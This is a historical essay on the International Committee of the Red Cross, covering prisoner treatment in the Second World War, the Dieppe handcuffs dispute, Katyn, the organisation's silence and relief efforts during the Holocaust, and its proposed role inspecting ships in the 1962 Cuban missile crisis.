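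Germany could have had reciprocal treatment of prisoners in 1941 but turned it down. Before invading the Soviet Union, its leaders had planned to feed their army from Soviet farmland and let much of the local population starve, and they had ordered troops to shoot captured political officers. The timing of the deaths also suggests that the prisoners' fate depended on German policy rather than on what the Soviets might do in return. About two million Soviet prisoners had died by February 1942. The death rate fell after Germany decided it needed the survivors as workers, well before the surrender of 91,000 Germans at Stalingrad in early 1943 gave the Soviets a large group of prisoners against whom they could retaliate.

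Treaty coverage explains less than the table might suggest. Poland had ratified the convention, but after overrunning the country, Germany declared that the Polish state no longer existed and refused to let Sweden act for Polish prisoners. It also made some of them work in munitions factories, which the convention prohibited. The Soviet Union had joined the separate 1929 convention on the wounded, so Germany was obliged to care for wounded Soviet prisoners, but it let them die along with the other Soviet prisoners.

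The case of the French prisoners complicates the argument about reciprocity, because it suggests that a captor can have reasons to keep prisoners alive other than fear for its own men. After the armistice of 1940, more than a million and a half French prisoners remained in Germany. France held no Germans to bargain with, yet only a few per cent of the French prisoners died. Germany wanted the collaborating government at Vichy to survive, and let a Vichy envoy look after them.

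Racial doctrine probably explains much of the difference between how Germany treated western and Soviet prisoners. It explains less about how the other captors treated theirs. The Soviet Union had no theory of German racial inferiority, but at least one in seven of its German prisoners died. Hunger must be a large part of the reason. Soviet civilians were starving too, and many of the 91,000 men captured at Stalingrad, of whom only about 6,000 came home, were already starving or sick with typhus when they surrendered.

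Food shortages elsewhere are harder to treat as a separate cause, because German and Japanese decisions about access for relief helped determine how much prisoners had to eat. Germany was short of food throughout the later part of the war, but it let parcels through to British prisoners while blocking arrangements that could have fed Soviet ones. Japan also restricted relief.

There were too few theatres, with too many differences between them, to measure how much each cause contributed. The most defensible reading is that intent explains the catastrophe in the east, and that reciprocity kept the treatment of prisoners tolerable in the west because both governments cared about their own men. The treaty gave those governments a detailed standard to bargain over.

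### The evidence from other wars

The political scientist James Morrow looked for the same pattern across the twentieth century. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes a dataset that records each side's conduct towards each enemy separately, so Germany's treatment of Britain is a different case from Britain's treatment of Germany. Morrow and Jo rated compliance separately on nine issues, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians. The data run from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991, according to the New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*.

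Morrow's main result in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) is that reciprocity is stronger when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that ratify are also more likely to comply, but ratification does not change how other governments behave. His later book, *Order within Anarchy*, adds that violations tend to come early in a war, and that compliance depends on how easily soldiers can break a rule on their own. For instance, a soldier can shoot a surrendering man without orders but can hardly start a gas attack alone.

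Morrow's *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009) explains this with game theory. Since no higher authority can punish states already at war with each other, a rule lasts only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that each side does best by keeping the rule as long as the other does, and each expects the other to keep it. When both sides ratify a treaty, they publicly confirm what they expect of each other. The law professor Eric Posner writes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a government may break a rule if it gains from doing so even when the enemy breaks it too, or if the rule hurts the enemy so much that nobody can expect the enemy to comply. Germany in 1941 fits the first condition well.

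This work covers many more wars than a comparison of three theatres, but it has a similar weakness. Governments that already intend to treat prisoners well may be more likely to ratify, in which case ratification predicts good conduct without causing much of it. Morrow himself reads a democracy's ratification as a signal of its intentions.

In *Barbed Wire Diplomacy* (2010), based on British, German, American and Swiss archival sources, Neville Wylie argues that historians have given too much weight to self-interest, reciprocity and racial preference in explaining why Germany treated British prisoners fairly well. He credits the British government's skill in working through the United States, Switzerland and the ICRC to maintain a relationship with Germany through five years of war. Wylie and Crossland report that most of the British protests that American diplomats delivered before December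 1941 received satisfactory replies, and that the Swiss later helped to avert several crises.

Wylie's evidence shows that intermediaries got results where each government wanted something from the other. It can't show that equally skilled diplomacy would have worked in Tokyo or for the Soviet prisoners. But it corrects a crude version of the reciprocity theory, in which only the number of prisoners each side holds matters. By that measure, Germany had the upper hand in 1940 and 1941, when it held tens of thousands of British soldiers and Britain held only a few thousand Germans. Intermediaries still had to carry complaints, verify them and propose a solution before either government retaliated.

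### Handcuffs after Dieppe

In the autumn of 1942, Britain and Germany nearly wrecked the arrangement. During the raid on the French port of Dieppe that August, German troops captured an Allied order to tie prisoners' hands. In early October, British commandos raided the Channel island of Sark, tied up several Germans and shot some of them when they tried to escape. Germany responded on 8 October by binding nearly 1,400 prisoners from Dieppe, most of them Canadians.

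Churchill's government retaliated by handcuffing the same number of Germans, many of them in camps in Canada. Germany then tripled the number of prisoners it handcuffed. Both governments had ratified a treaty that explicitly banned reprisals against prisoners, and both broke it within days. Each presented its measure as a response to the other side's crime, as governments had done in the First World War.

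Britain was in a weak position because Germany held more prisoners and cared less about the publicity. Hitler later remarked that handcuffing officers had "a splendid effect". Canada's position was worse because most of the prisoners Germany handcuffed were Canadian, and Canadian guards had to handcuff Germans, some of whom rioted at a camp in Ontario.

The Swiss government and the ICRC offered to help settle the dispute, and relatives of the British prisoners objected strongly to the reprisals. According to Wylie, Churchill backed down mainly because Canada was determined to unshackle the prisoners it held even if he did not agree. Britain and Canada took the handcuffs off on 12 December, after a Swiss appeal. Germany did not follow until November 1943, although by then many guards had stopped enforcing the rule.

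Here tit for tat left several thousand men in handcuffs and won no concession from Germany, although it is supposed to teach each side that cruelty brings no benefit. It ended because one side gave up without getting anything in return. Neither government let the quarrel destroy the rest of the system, and visits and parcels continued, but officials in Geneva could not count on that at the time. According to Favez, in *The Red Cross and the Holocaust*, the ICRC dropped a public appeal on behalf of civilians that October partly because it feared that Germany would repudiate the conventions over the handcuffs.

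### The graves at Katyn

In April 1943, German radio announced that the German army had found the graves of thousands of Polish officers in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk, and blamed the Soviet secret police for the massacre. The German Red Cross and the Polish government in exile in London both asked the ICRC to take part in an investigation. The Polish government had been asking Moscow for more than a year where its missing officers were.

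The ICRC had told the belligerents in September 1939 that it would not act as a commission of inquiry on its own authority, and would help to set one up only if the parties agreed. It now replied that it would help choose neutral experts if all the parties concerned asked it to. The Soviet Union, as the accused, was one of those parties, and it did not ask. It accused the Poles of helping Hitler and broke off relations with their government on 25 April. The Poles soon withdrew their request.

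Germany assembled its own panel of forensic doctors, nearly all from countries it had occupied or was allied with. François Naville, a professor in Geneva, took part in a private capacity. The panel dated the killings to the spring of 1940, when the Soviet Union controlled the area. In 1944, a Soviet commission blamed the Germans. The Soviet government admitted in 1990 that the panel was right. Its secret police had shot nearly 22,000 Poles at Katyn and several other places.

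The ICRC's condition gave the murderers a veto over the investigation. Any body that needs the consent of everyone involved will have this problem, since the party with the most to hide has the most reason to refuse. But the ICRC had serious reasons to insist on it. Its experts would have worked on ground held by the German army, with witnesses supplied by the Germans, while Germany was using the graves to split the Allies. A correct finding would have greatly helped German propaganda. It might also have ended the small remaining chance of getting delegates to the German prisoners in Soviet camps.

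That chance came to nothing anyway, as Moscow kept ICRC delegates out for the rest of the war. Until 1949 it also boycotted the meetings that prepared the new Geneva Conventions, citing the ICRC's wartime conduct. According to Wylie and Crossland, the ICRC's entanglement in the Katyn affair helped expose it to charges of collaboration with Germany, even though it had declined to investigate.

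## 1942–1945: the silence on the Holocaust

While ICRC delegates were inspecting prisoner-of-war camps in Germany, the German state murdered about six million Jews, mostly in places that no delegate entered. The treaties gave civilians little protection from an occupying army and none from their own government. A Red Cross conference in Tokyo had adopted a draft treaty on enemy civilians in 1934, but governments had not ratified it when the war began. In the autumn of 1939 the ICRC persuaded Germany, Britain and France to treat enemy nationals stranded and interned on their soil like prisoners of war. The agreement did not cover the Jews of Vienna or Warsaw, who had not been stranded in an enemy country.

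### What Geneva knew

In December 1939, Max Huber asked the German Red Cross to let delegates visit Jews whom Germany had deported from Vienna to Poland. It refused. According to the ICRC's own account of the Holocaust, the organisation then stopped asking about Jews directly and asked only about the victims of arrests and deportations in general, although most of them were clearly Jews.

The German Red Cross was a poor channel for such questions. The Nazi Party controlled it, and the man who ran it in practice, Ernst Grawitz, was the chief medical officer of the SS. When a family asked the ICRC about a deportee, the ICRC asked the German Red Cross, which asked the secret police, who asked the camps. The ICRC enquired this way about Olga Benario Prestes, a resistance fighter in the Ravensbrück concentration camp. Her mother-in-law was trying to get her to Mexico, but the Nazis murdered Benario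 Prestes.

In a letter of 29 April 1942, the German Red Cross told the ICRC that it would give no more information about "non-Aryan" detainees and asked it to stop enquiring. The translator John Fletcher, in his *Introduction* to the English edition of Favez's book, dates a similar refusal to August 1941. These may have been separate refusals, since the one Fletcher describes concerned Jews held by the German police, while the April letter, according to Arolsen Archives, concerned people deported from the occupied territories.

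Reports of killing reached Geneva. National Societies had been sending news of the persecution since 1940–41, including mass shootings by the SS in the East. The Swiss government had its own informants, including its consul in Cologne, who in November 1941 reported massacres in the East and a planned transport of 1,000 Jews to Minsk. In early August 1942, Gerhart Riegner of the World Jewish Congress told the American vice-consul in Geneva that a German businessman had described a plan under discussion to exterminate all the Jews in German-held territory, according to DocsTeach, which publishes the consulate's letter. Riegner had once been Carl Burckhardt's student, and Fletcher writes that he apparently told Burckhardt too. Friends in the German Foreign Ministry seem to have given Burckhardt similar information.

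When the American consul, Paul Squire, questioned him on 7 November 1942, Burckhardt confirmed that Hitler had ordered Germany to be made *judenfrei*, free of Jews. He added that there was nowhere to resettle them, making clear that the order meant killing them. The ICRC had decided against a public appeal more than three weeks earlier, so the conversation does not prove what its members knew when they decided. But François Bugnion, then an ICRC director, said in his 2002 speech *Dialogue with the past* that there was no doubt that senior officials had learned of the genocide by the summer of 1942.

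Jean Pictet, who worked closely with Huber during the war, remembered it differently in an interview with the film-maker Claude Lanzmann (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Transcript of the Shoah Interview with Jean Pictet*). He said that in October 1942 the staff knew terrible things were happening in some camps, but that he did not believe in an extermination until 1943. Experience, he said, had taught them to distrust stories of atrocities and "deduct a zero" from the numbers.

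Both accounts may be true. Burckhardt could have known more than he told the secretariat, and the ICRC regrets that its archives contain no record of his informal talks with Huber. It seems likely that at least one leading member understood the plan by October, and that the others had enough reports to know that Germany was killing civilians on a huge scale.

### The meeting of 14 October 1942

The appeal that Pictet drafted that summer covered the conduct of the whole war: the bombing of cities, the tightening of the blockade, the fate of prisoners of war whom the 1929 convention did not protect, and the deportation, hostage-taking and killing of civilians. It would have embarrassed both sides, because Britain was bombing German cities and running the blockade of Europe.

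The passage on civilians was vague. It referred to "certain categories" of people of various nationalities who, for reasons connected with the war, had lost their liberty or become deportees or hostages. It said some were even in danger of losing their lives, often for acts they had not committed. The draft did not mention Jews. Its wording fits hostages shot in revenge for resistance attacks much better than families gassed because they were Jewish. Pictet told Lanzmann that this was a toned-down fourth version and that his first had been far more striking. When he reread the fourth version years later, he thought it rather unimportant.

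The committee's members gave their views in writing before they met. Arolsen Archives, following Favez, reports that 21 of the 23 supported a public appeal. Marguerite Frick-Cramer, who had become the committee's first woman member in 1918, was among them. But Fletcher writes that the supporters could not agree on what form the appeal should take.

One of the 23 was Philipp Etter, a serving member of the Swiss government who also held the one-year post of president of Switzerland in 1942. The government feared that the appeal would provoke Hitler while Germany and its allies surrounded the country and the German army was still advancing. At the plenary session on 14 October, Etter spoke against the appeal, which Bugnion thinks certainly helped tip the balance. After two hours the members voted almost unanimously to remain silent, according to The Spectator's *The ‘rumours’ we chose to ignore*.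 The draft would have revealed nothing about Auschwitz, although the magazine describes the members as deciding whether to reveal what they knew about it.

Huber's role is less clear. Arolsen Archives reports that Huber, the ICRC's president, restrained the other members, but Pictet recalled that Huber had accepted the draft.

### Reasons given then and later

According to Bugnion's summary of the letters and minutes, even the strongest supporters of an appeal in 1942 thought it would change nothing. Members feared for the work with prisoners of war, and some did not want to embarrass the Swiss authorities. They were more nervous because Germany had begun tying up the Dieppe prisoners six days before the meeting.

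Decades later, Pictet gave Lanzmann further reasons for the silence. He said that the ICRC had no legal basis for helping what he called political detainees, a term in which he included Jews, and that it protested only about facts its own delegates had observed. He repeated his argument that it had to choose between justice and charity. He also said that protest was often a way to ease one's conscience, and that silent work could take more courage. In a 1988 letter to Favez, the ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, added that an appeal might have made matters worse for the Jews.

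Some of these are good arguments, but they do not appear in Bugnion's summary of what members said in 1942. The rule about observed facts is particularly weak. Lanzmann pointed out that it was circular, since a government could prevent any protest by closing its camps to delegates. The ICRC had also broken the rule in 1918, when it condemned gas attacks even though captors generally kept its delegates well away from the fighting.

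Sommaruga's letter, at least as Fletcher summarises it, omits one of the three reasons from 1942, the wish to spare the Swiss government. That reason was the hardest to defend publicly, and it most damages the ICRC's claim to independence. According to Pictet, the Swiss government provided half of the organisation's own resources during the war.

### Parcels for people with an address

The ICRC kept making private requests instead of appealing publicly. Its chief delegate in Berlin, Roland Marti, had given the German Foreign Ministry a note on 24 September 1942, three weeks before the meeting. The note unsuccessfully proposed giving foreign detainees, on a reciprocal basis, the same rights as civilian internees to letters, parcels and visits.

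In January 1943, Germany allowed the ICRC to send parcels to foreign concentration-camp prisoners whose names and whereabouts the ICRC knew. Farré traces this to an October 1942 decision by Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to let relatives send food to some prisoners. He thinks the parcels helped the SS maintain a hierarchy of privileges among prisoners. Persuasion by the ICRC therefore probably played little part in Germany's concession.

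The ICRC started with the names of about 50 camp prisoners. It sent each of them a parcel and got signed receipts back. By March 1945 it had details of 56,000 people, while the camps held an estimated 700,000. The ICRC needed a name and address to send a parcel, which excluded the Jews whom Germany sent to the extermination camps. Most were dead within hours of arriving, and nobody outside had an address for them.

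The number of parcels is disputed. The ICRC's account of the Holocaust gives 122,000 up to May 1945, and Pictet spoke of 1.6 million. Farré uses 751,000, because Pictet's total includes parcels delivered after the German surrender and dates from a time when the ICRC faced criticism. By comparison, western Allied prisoners of war received more than 24 million parcels through Geneva.

The Allies were partly responsible for this gap. They demanded the same blockade checks for this food as for soldiers' parcels, but Germany would not admit delegates to the concentration camps to carry them out. So for a long time the ICRC had to find supplies within Europe, where food was short. Supply improved in 1944, after President Roosevelt set up the War Refugee Board to rescue Jews and other persecuted minorities. That summer the Americans also released food salvaged from a sunken ship, the *Cristina*.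 The food had not been sent to prisoners of war because it might have spoiled, and the ICRC made it into 25,600 parcels for the camps.

The SS stole much of what arrived. Survivors of Mauthausen said that guards had made prisoners sign for parcels and then eaten the contents. Eugen Kogon, a former prisoner at Buchenwald, described how seven railway wagons holding more than 21,000 parcels disappeared in March 1945. Parcels that did reach prisoners could also harm them. The ICRC had copied the contents from parcels for soldiers, and Farré reports that the rich food killed some of the weakest prisoners.

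### Theresienstadt and Auschwitz

The demand for checks also helps to explain the ICRC's most notorious visit. On 23 June 1944, a delegate named Maurice Rossel went to Theresienstadt, a ghetto north of Prague, with two Danish representatives. To prepare for the visit, the SS had sent prisoners to Auschwitz to make the ghetto look less crowded, and had added shops, schools and a bank. SS officers walked Rossel through the ghetto. He had no chance to talk with the Jewish prisoners, and he wrote a rather favourable report.

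Pictet insisted that Rossel had not been fooled and had simply described what he saw. When Lanzmann replied that the report expressed no reservations at all, Pictet agreed. He also said that the ICRC never sent it to anyone and left it in a drawer. Critics whom Farré cites say that German propagandists used both the visit and the report to give a false picture of the camps. Even if the ICRC never sent out the report, the visit was useful to Germany, and an unpublished report could not correct the impression the visit made.

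Farré sees the visit as part of the parcel operation. The ICRC needed to tell the Allies that its delegates had been inside a camp, and it hoped to get into others. He thinks the ICRC was probably letting itself be duped, because most of its camp visits that year amounted to a meeting with the officers. The delegates had no control over who got the food in the parcels. Such a visit, without private interviews, let the captor take credit for openness at very little risk.

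On 27 September 1944, Rossel went to Auschwitz. He talked with a man he took to be the commandant but could not enter the camp, where the SS was still gassing people. The visit seems to have made little impression in Geneva. When Lanzmann asked Pictet about it, Pictet said he knew of no such visit.

### Budapest

In Hungary the ICRC was dealing with the government of a German ally rather than with Germany itself. Friedrich Born took over as delegate in Budapest on 17 May 1944, two days after the SS began deporting the Jews of the provinces to Auschwitz. By 7 July the SS had deported almost all of them, and Born could not stop it.

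That month he got the government's permission to certify Jews in Budapest as holders of immigration papers for Latin American countries. German-controlled territory surrounded Hungary, so they could not leave, but the certificates gave them some protection. He also set up about 60 homes for 7,000 to 8,000 children and took the Jewish community's hospitals and kitchens under his protection. He hired some 3,000 people, mostly Jews, to run all this and gave them staff papers.

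Officials generally respected these measures until 15 October, when the fascist Arrow Cross seized power. Within days it drove more than 50,000 Jews towards the German border. Born stopped the last convoys, of about 7,500 people, from leaving. No convention gave him the right to do any of this. He succeeded where he did because some Hungarian officials still cared what a neutral organisation thought of them, or perhaps how the Allies would treat them after the war.

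### The last weeks

By early 1945 the ICRC had more means to help camp prisoners. The War Refugee Board had 300,000 parcels waiting in Sweden, and the Allies provided 468 trucks to supply prisoners of war. On the way back, the trucks could carry freed camp prisoners to Switzerland. Some SS leaders were now trying to improve their standing with the Allies. On 12 March, Burckhardt met Ernst Kaltenbrunner, the head of the Reich's security police, near the Swiss border. According to Fletcher, they agreed that the ICRC would take the surviving camp prisoners under its protection, but most camp commandants refused to cooperate.

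In April, trucks took 299 Frenchwomen and one Pole from Ravensbrück to Switzerland, and France released 454 German civilians in exchange. Three convoys then brought 780 prisoners out of Mauthausen. An ICRC report of June 1945 counted 6,098 people brought out in all, compared with about 17,000 by the Swedish Red Cross. The Swedish Red Cross's vice-president, Folke Bernadotte, had gone to see Himmler in person, while Burckhardt refused to travel to Berlin.

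Farré's account of one convoy shows how improvised these missions were. The delegate Jean-Louis Barth left the Swiss border on 13 April and took three days to drive 450 kilometres to the Flossenbürg camp. He was turned back twice, first by a battle and then by drunken guards. He gave the guards chocolate to let him feed some Soviet prisoners on the road, left his remaining 1,200 parcels at a prisoner-of-war camp and went home. The ICRC had recruited most of the delegates only days earlier and given them eight days of training.

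Some delegates showed great courage. Willy Pfister handed out food along the route of a death march from Sachsenhausen. At Mauthausen, Louis Haefliger helped to arrange the surrender of the camp. The ICRC credits him with the reversal of an order to blow up an underground factory with about 40,000 prisoners inside. Farré is less certain, because an SS officer also claimed to have prevented the explosion. Haefliger later said the ICRC had forced him to resign for seeking help from American troops.

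### Would an appeal have helped?

Sommaruga's letter of 1988 is the fullest official defence of the silence. He argued that the Nazis were determined to kill the Jews and that no appeal from Geneva would have stopped them. By making one, the ICRC might have lost its access to prisoners of war, whom it could help. He said that discreet work had achieved a little, mainly for foreigners in German hands, but that the position of the Jews in Germany and occupied Poland was hopeless. He also thought Favez had paid too little attention to the delegates in the field and to the ICRC's many other duties. He conceded that the ICRC had been slow to see how exceptional the genocide was and to rethink its priorities.

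Favez had reached a harsher verdict after a six-year study of the ICRC's own archives. He concluded that the organisation "really should have spoken out" and had never thrown "the full weight of its moral authority" behind these victims. He also argued that it could have done much more between its tiny relief operation and a public denunciation, and asked why Huber or Burckhardt had not gone to Berlin or sent a letter of protest to Hitler or Himmler. Bugnion, although an ICRC official, agreed, and held the timidity of its private approaches against the organisation even more than its public silence.

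Farré thinks this argument has received too much attention. Aid workers such as Bernard Kouchner, a co-founder of Médecins Sans Frontières, used the ICRC's silence to justify more outspoken humanitarian work, and historians then kept returning to the same moral question. Farré would rather ask who supplied the food, who controlled the trucks and what the ICRC was set up to do. In his view, it brought relief to the camps late and badly because it had to adapt its prisoner-of-war relief system in a few months, and because the Allied governments that paid for it had shown little interest in the camps before 1944.

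**The danger to prisoners of war.** Some evidence supports this part of the defence. Pictet spoke of a veiled threat to expel the delegates, and of a threat by Hitler to repudiate the Geneva Conventions. The British prepared for a repudiation. A cabinet document of 22 October 1942, which an online archive lists as *How to handle potential german actions towards Geneva Convention* (2018), deals with what to do if Germany denounced the treaty.

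But Germany also benefited from the system, since Allied parcels fed prisoners it would otherwise have had to feed. The visits and parcels continued even during the handcuffs dispute. In 1917 the ICRC had accused Germany by name of torpedoing hospital ships, and Germany had not expelled its delegates. A vague text that also criticised bombing and the blockade would probably not have had a worse effect, though a direct accusation of genocide would have been more dangerous.

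The danger to prisoners of war also fell after the German surrender in Tunisia in May 1943, because the western Allies then held far more German prisoners and Germany had more to lose by ending the arrangement. The committee apparently never voted on an appeal again. Fear for the prisoners is a reasonable excuse for its silence in October 1942, but a much weaker one for its silence over the next two and a half years.

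**The effect of a protest.** In December 1942, the Allied governments publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews, and Germany went on killing them. This supports Sommaruga, at least as far as Hitler is concerned. But a protest could also have reached Germany's allies. In July 1944, the Hungarian regent, Miklós Horthy, halted the deportations after appeals from the pope, President Roosevelt and the king of Sweden. Germany was losing the war by then, so the appeals were probably not his only reason, and most of the Jews in the Hungarian provinces were already dead. Still, the halt shows that outside pressure could matter where Germany needed an ally's cooperation.

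The ICRC came close to accepting this. After Favez finished his study, the ICRC's director general, Jacques Moreillon, issued a statement that JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported as the first admission that the ICRC could probably have saved more Jews, particularly in Hungary and Romania. He added that it could have pressed the Allies and neutral countries, above all Switzerland, harder to let refugees in. A public statement from Geneva in 1942 might have helped get refugees admitted, and might have persuaded some people who reported for deportation to hide instead, though nobody can say how many. The evidence doesn't support the claim that an appeal would have saved no one.

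Germany had no treaty duty to admit delegates to its concentration camps, but the right of initiative left the ICRC free to ask. Huber had boasted of this freedom to a group of German journalists in 1940. "This lack of rights is perhaps the secret of our organisation's strength", he told them, adding that no mandate fixed in advance bound the committee.

The ICRC had used this freedom before. Burckhardt visited Dachau and two other concentration camps in the mid-1930s, and another representative returned to Dachau in 1938. Germany consented to these visits, which no convention covered. *Des humanitaires en eaux troubles* (Herrmann and Palmieri, 2009) treats them as part of the appeasement of Germany, in line with Swiss policy, though others saw them as a humanitarian victory. Although the visits do not show that asking was enough, they do show that the lack of a treaty was no reason to stop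 asking at the highest level.

Farré's explanation works best for the relief operation. The ICRC could not have sent 300,000 parcels in 1942 because nobody had given it any, and greater determination would not have got them through the blockade. Logistics explain much less about the diplomacy, since Huber could have written to Himmler without any transport. Farré's evidence also suggests that the organisation's structure made it cautious, since it depended on the Allies for supplies and was closely tied to a Swiss government that wanted no trouble with Germany. This helps to explain why the members chose silence, but does not justify it.

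The October 1942 decision not to issue a public appeal was defensible given what the members could be sure of that day, though the Swiss government should have had no part in it. The ICRC's failure to send anyone senior to Berlin, Budapest or Bucharest over the next eighteen months is much harder to defend. A private mission would have kept to its confidentiality rule and risked far less than an appeal.

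### The ICRC's admissions

The ICRC was slow to apologize. Farré writes in a footnote that it called Auschwitz "the greatest failure" in its history in 1995, on the 60th anniversary of the camp's liberation. That anniversary was in 2005, as was the ICRC statement he cites, *Commemorating the liberation of Auschwitz*. But the phrase had already appeared in *Fiftieth anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz concentration camp*, the ICRC's report on the ceremonies of January 1995. Sommaruga attended those ceremonies and publicly regretted the Red Cross's mistakes and shortcomings.

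In October 1997 the ICRC's director of archives, George Willemin, brought 60,000 pages of wartime documents to Yad Vashem, the Holocaust memorial in Jerusalem. There, JTA reported, he called the ICRC's silence "the heart of the moral failure".

The ICRC's most formal admission is *The Nazi genocide and other persecutions*, which its governing assembly adopted on 27 April 2006. The assembly regretted the ICRC's "past errors and omissions" and said the organisation had not done everything in its power. It named the wish to protect Switzerland's relations with the warring states as one reason for the silence, and described the ICRC as a prisoner of its traditional procedures and an overly narrow legal framework. Like Bugnion, it put more weight on the failure to pursue high-level diplomacy than on the failure to issue the appeal.

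Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, went further on 28 April 2015, at an event held jointly with the World Jewish Congress. According to The Forward's *Red Cross Admits World War II Failings as Holocaust Spread*, he said the organisation had "lost its moral compass" and treated Nazi Germany as a "regular partner" that occasionally broke the law. The ICRC's *Auschwitz Liberation Commemoration*, for the 80th anniversary in 2025, called the organisation's record "a failure to speak out and protect".

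## 1962: the request to inspect ships bound for Cuba

When the ICRC appealed against gas in 1918, it could offer no way to check that an army had given gas up. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in principle that the ICRC should check ships for weapons. The Soviet agreement was surprising because Moscow had kept ICRC delegates out of its camps throughout the Second World War and boycotted the ICRC's meetings for years afterwards.

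On 14 October, American spy planes photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy revealed them on 22 October and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop more weapons from arriving. Both sides put their nuclear forces on alert, and on 27 October Soviet air defences shot down an American plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. But the Americans would not lift the quarantine until someone could assure them that ships still sailing to Cuba carried no weapons.

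### An offer and a list of three inspectors

On the evening of 25 October, the ICRC's delegate general, Gallopin, visited the UN's European office in Geneva. On behalf of the ICRC's president, Léopold Boissier, he informally offered the UN's acting Secretary-General, U Thant, any help the ICRC could give. Fischer (2001), in *The ICRC and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis*, found no earlier contact between the two organisations during the crisis.

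The message reached U Thant's chief aide, C. V. Narasimhan, on 26 October. That evening Narasimhan sat in on a meeting at which U Thant suggested to the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, that observers from neutral countries or the Red Cross might check arriving ships for arms. Fischer concludes that Boissier probably gave U Thant the idea, and the timing supports that conclusion.

In *Telegram from Soviet delegate to the United Nations V. A. Zorin* (1962), Zorin told Moscow that he had objected to the proposed checks on three grounds: the Soviet Union would keep its word, further arms deliveries would be easy to detect anyway, and the checks would interfere in Cuba's domestic affairs.

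Three days later the Soviet government accepted the idea. *Record of Conversation between Soviet Deputy Foreign Minister Kuznetsov and UN Secretary* (Kuznetsov, 1962) lists the three options U Thant had proposed: American ships could monitor the Soviet ones, neutral countries could check them, or the Red Cross could share the work. Vasili Kuznetsov, whom Moscow had just sent to New York, said Red Cross representatives could board Soviet ships if the Americans would not otherwise lift the blockade. In his *Telegram from Soviet Deputy Foreign Minister Kuznetsov to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), he described this as a temporary measure for two to three weeks.

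None of these records explains why the Soviets preferred the ICRC. Willy Bretscher, a Swiss member of parliament, suggested in a newspaper editorial that they wanted the inspection to look like a humanitarian operation, so that they could retreat without losing face. Fischer shows that the proposal did not come from Moscow, although many people believed at the time that it did. But the Soviets did choose the ICRC from U Thant's list, so Bretscher may still have been right about their motive.

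John McCloy, one of Kennedy's negotiators in New York, telephoned Secretary of State Dean Rusk with the news. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between McCloy and Rusk, October 29*, Rusk asked whether the Red Cross would "take on a political job like that". McCloy said that Kuznetsov wanted neutral inspectors and did not want them to board from American warships. Rusk replied, "Make it Swiss then." Bundy noted in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 29* that Kennedy agreed the same day to ask the Red Cross to inspect all ships sailing to Cuba from Soviet-bloc ports.

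Kuznetsov would have preferred inspectors from neutral countries that belonged to the UN, which Switzerland did not. U Thant told him that only the ICRC could appoint its people and that about 95 per cent of them were usually Swiss. Kuznetsov seems not to have raised another possible objection, that Switzerland had represented American interests in Cuba since 1961. Dodis' *60 years of the Cuban missile crisis*, an online guide to Swiss diplomatic documents, describes this role.

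### The ICRC's conditions

The UN's representative in Geneva, Pier Spinelli, put the request to Boissier on 29 October. (Maurer (2017), a later ICRC president, said in *Humanitarian action and the pursuit of peace* that U Thant telephoned Boissier himself, but the UN and Swiss cables point to Spinelli.) Boissier agreed in principle, provided that the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba all made a formal request and the ICRC's members approved.

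The first plan was to inspect ships in port. Thalmann (1962) reported in *Cable from Swiss observer at the United Nations (Thalmann)* that this would take about 30 Swiss inspectors, six for each of five Cuban ports. But Fidel Castro was furious that Khrushchev had settled with Kennedy without consulting him. When U Thant flew to Havana on 30 October, Castro refused to admit UN inspectors to the missile sites or ICRC inspectors to the ports. He said that what the Soviets allowed on the high seas was their own business.

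The inspections would therefore have to take place at sea, where they were less useful. The State Department's *Telegram 1153 to USUN, October 31*, had urged American negotiators to make every effort to get the inspectors into the ports, where they could examine the cargo as it was unloaded, because at sea they could not get far into a loaded hold.

The ICRC's members met on 31 October and 1 November and decided to send Paul Rüegger, a Swiss ambassador and former ICRC president, to negotiate in New York. He met U Thant on 6 November and proposed that the ICRC recruit all the inspectors and station them on neutral ships. The UN would instruct the inspectors, after consulting the ICRC, and supervise their work. Inspectors who could not do their job would report that to UN headquarters. Under these terms the ICRC would supply trusted people but would not be directly responsible for the inspections.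 U Thant broadly agreed.

Rüegger also insisted on Cuba's consent, even for inspections outside its waters. A similar condition had let the Soviet Union block an inquiry into the Katyn graves in 1943. This time all the parties agreed. Cuba's delegate told Rüegger on 7 November that his government would not oppose inspections on the high seas, and by 9 November Cuba had given its consent and a draft agreement was ready.

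### Disputes over ships, searches and dates

While the ICRC was considering the request, UN officials and Soviet diplomats had begun to work out the details. In *Telegram from Soviet Deputy Foreign Minister V.V. Kuznetsov*, Kuznetsov and Zorin (1962) described an American plan that Narasimhan had explained to them on 3 November. One ship would wait off Havana and another in the strait between Cuba and Haiti. Each would carry two groups of eight inspectors, 32 people in all.

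The Soviets asked why so many inspectors were needed, since Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, had said they might only question passing ships by radio. Narasimhan answered that this would often be enough, but that inspectors must have the right to check papers and search holds. The Soviet diplomats decided to insist on radio questions alone, which would have left inspectors relying on each captain's word about whether he had missiles on board.

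The State Department wanted much more. It expected about 100 ships to reach Cuba over three to four weeks to collect the dismantled equipment, and estimated that each ship entering a port would need ten inspectors a day. On those figures, four or five ships would arrive each day and need 40 to 50 inspectors. The inspectors would examine at least some of the cargo and need enough technical knowledge to recognise "offensive equipment". The Americans also wanted to inspect ships of any flag coming from Soviet-bloc ports, but Kuznetsov would speak only for Soviet ships.

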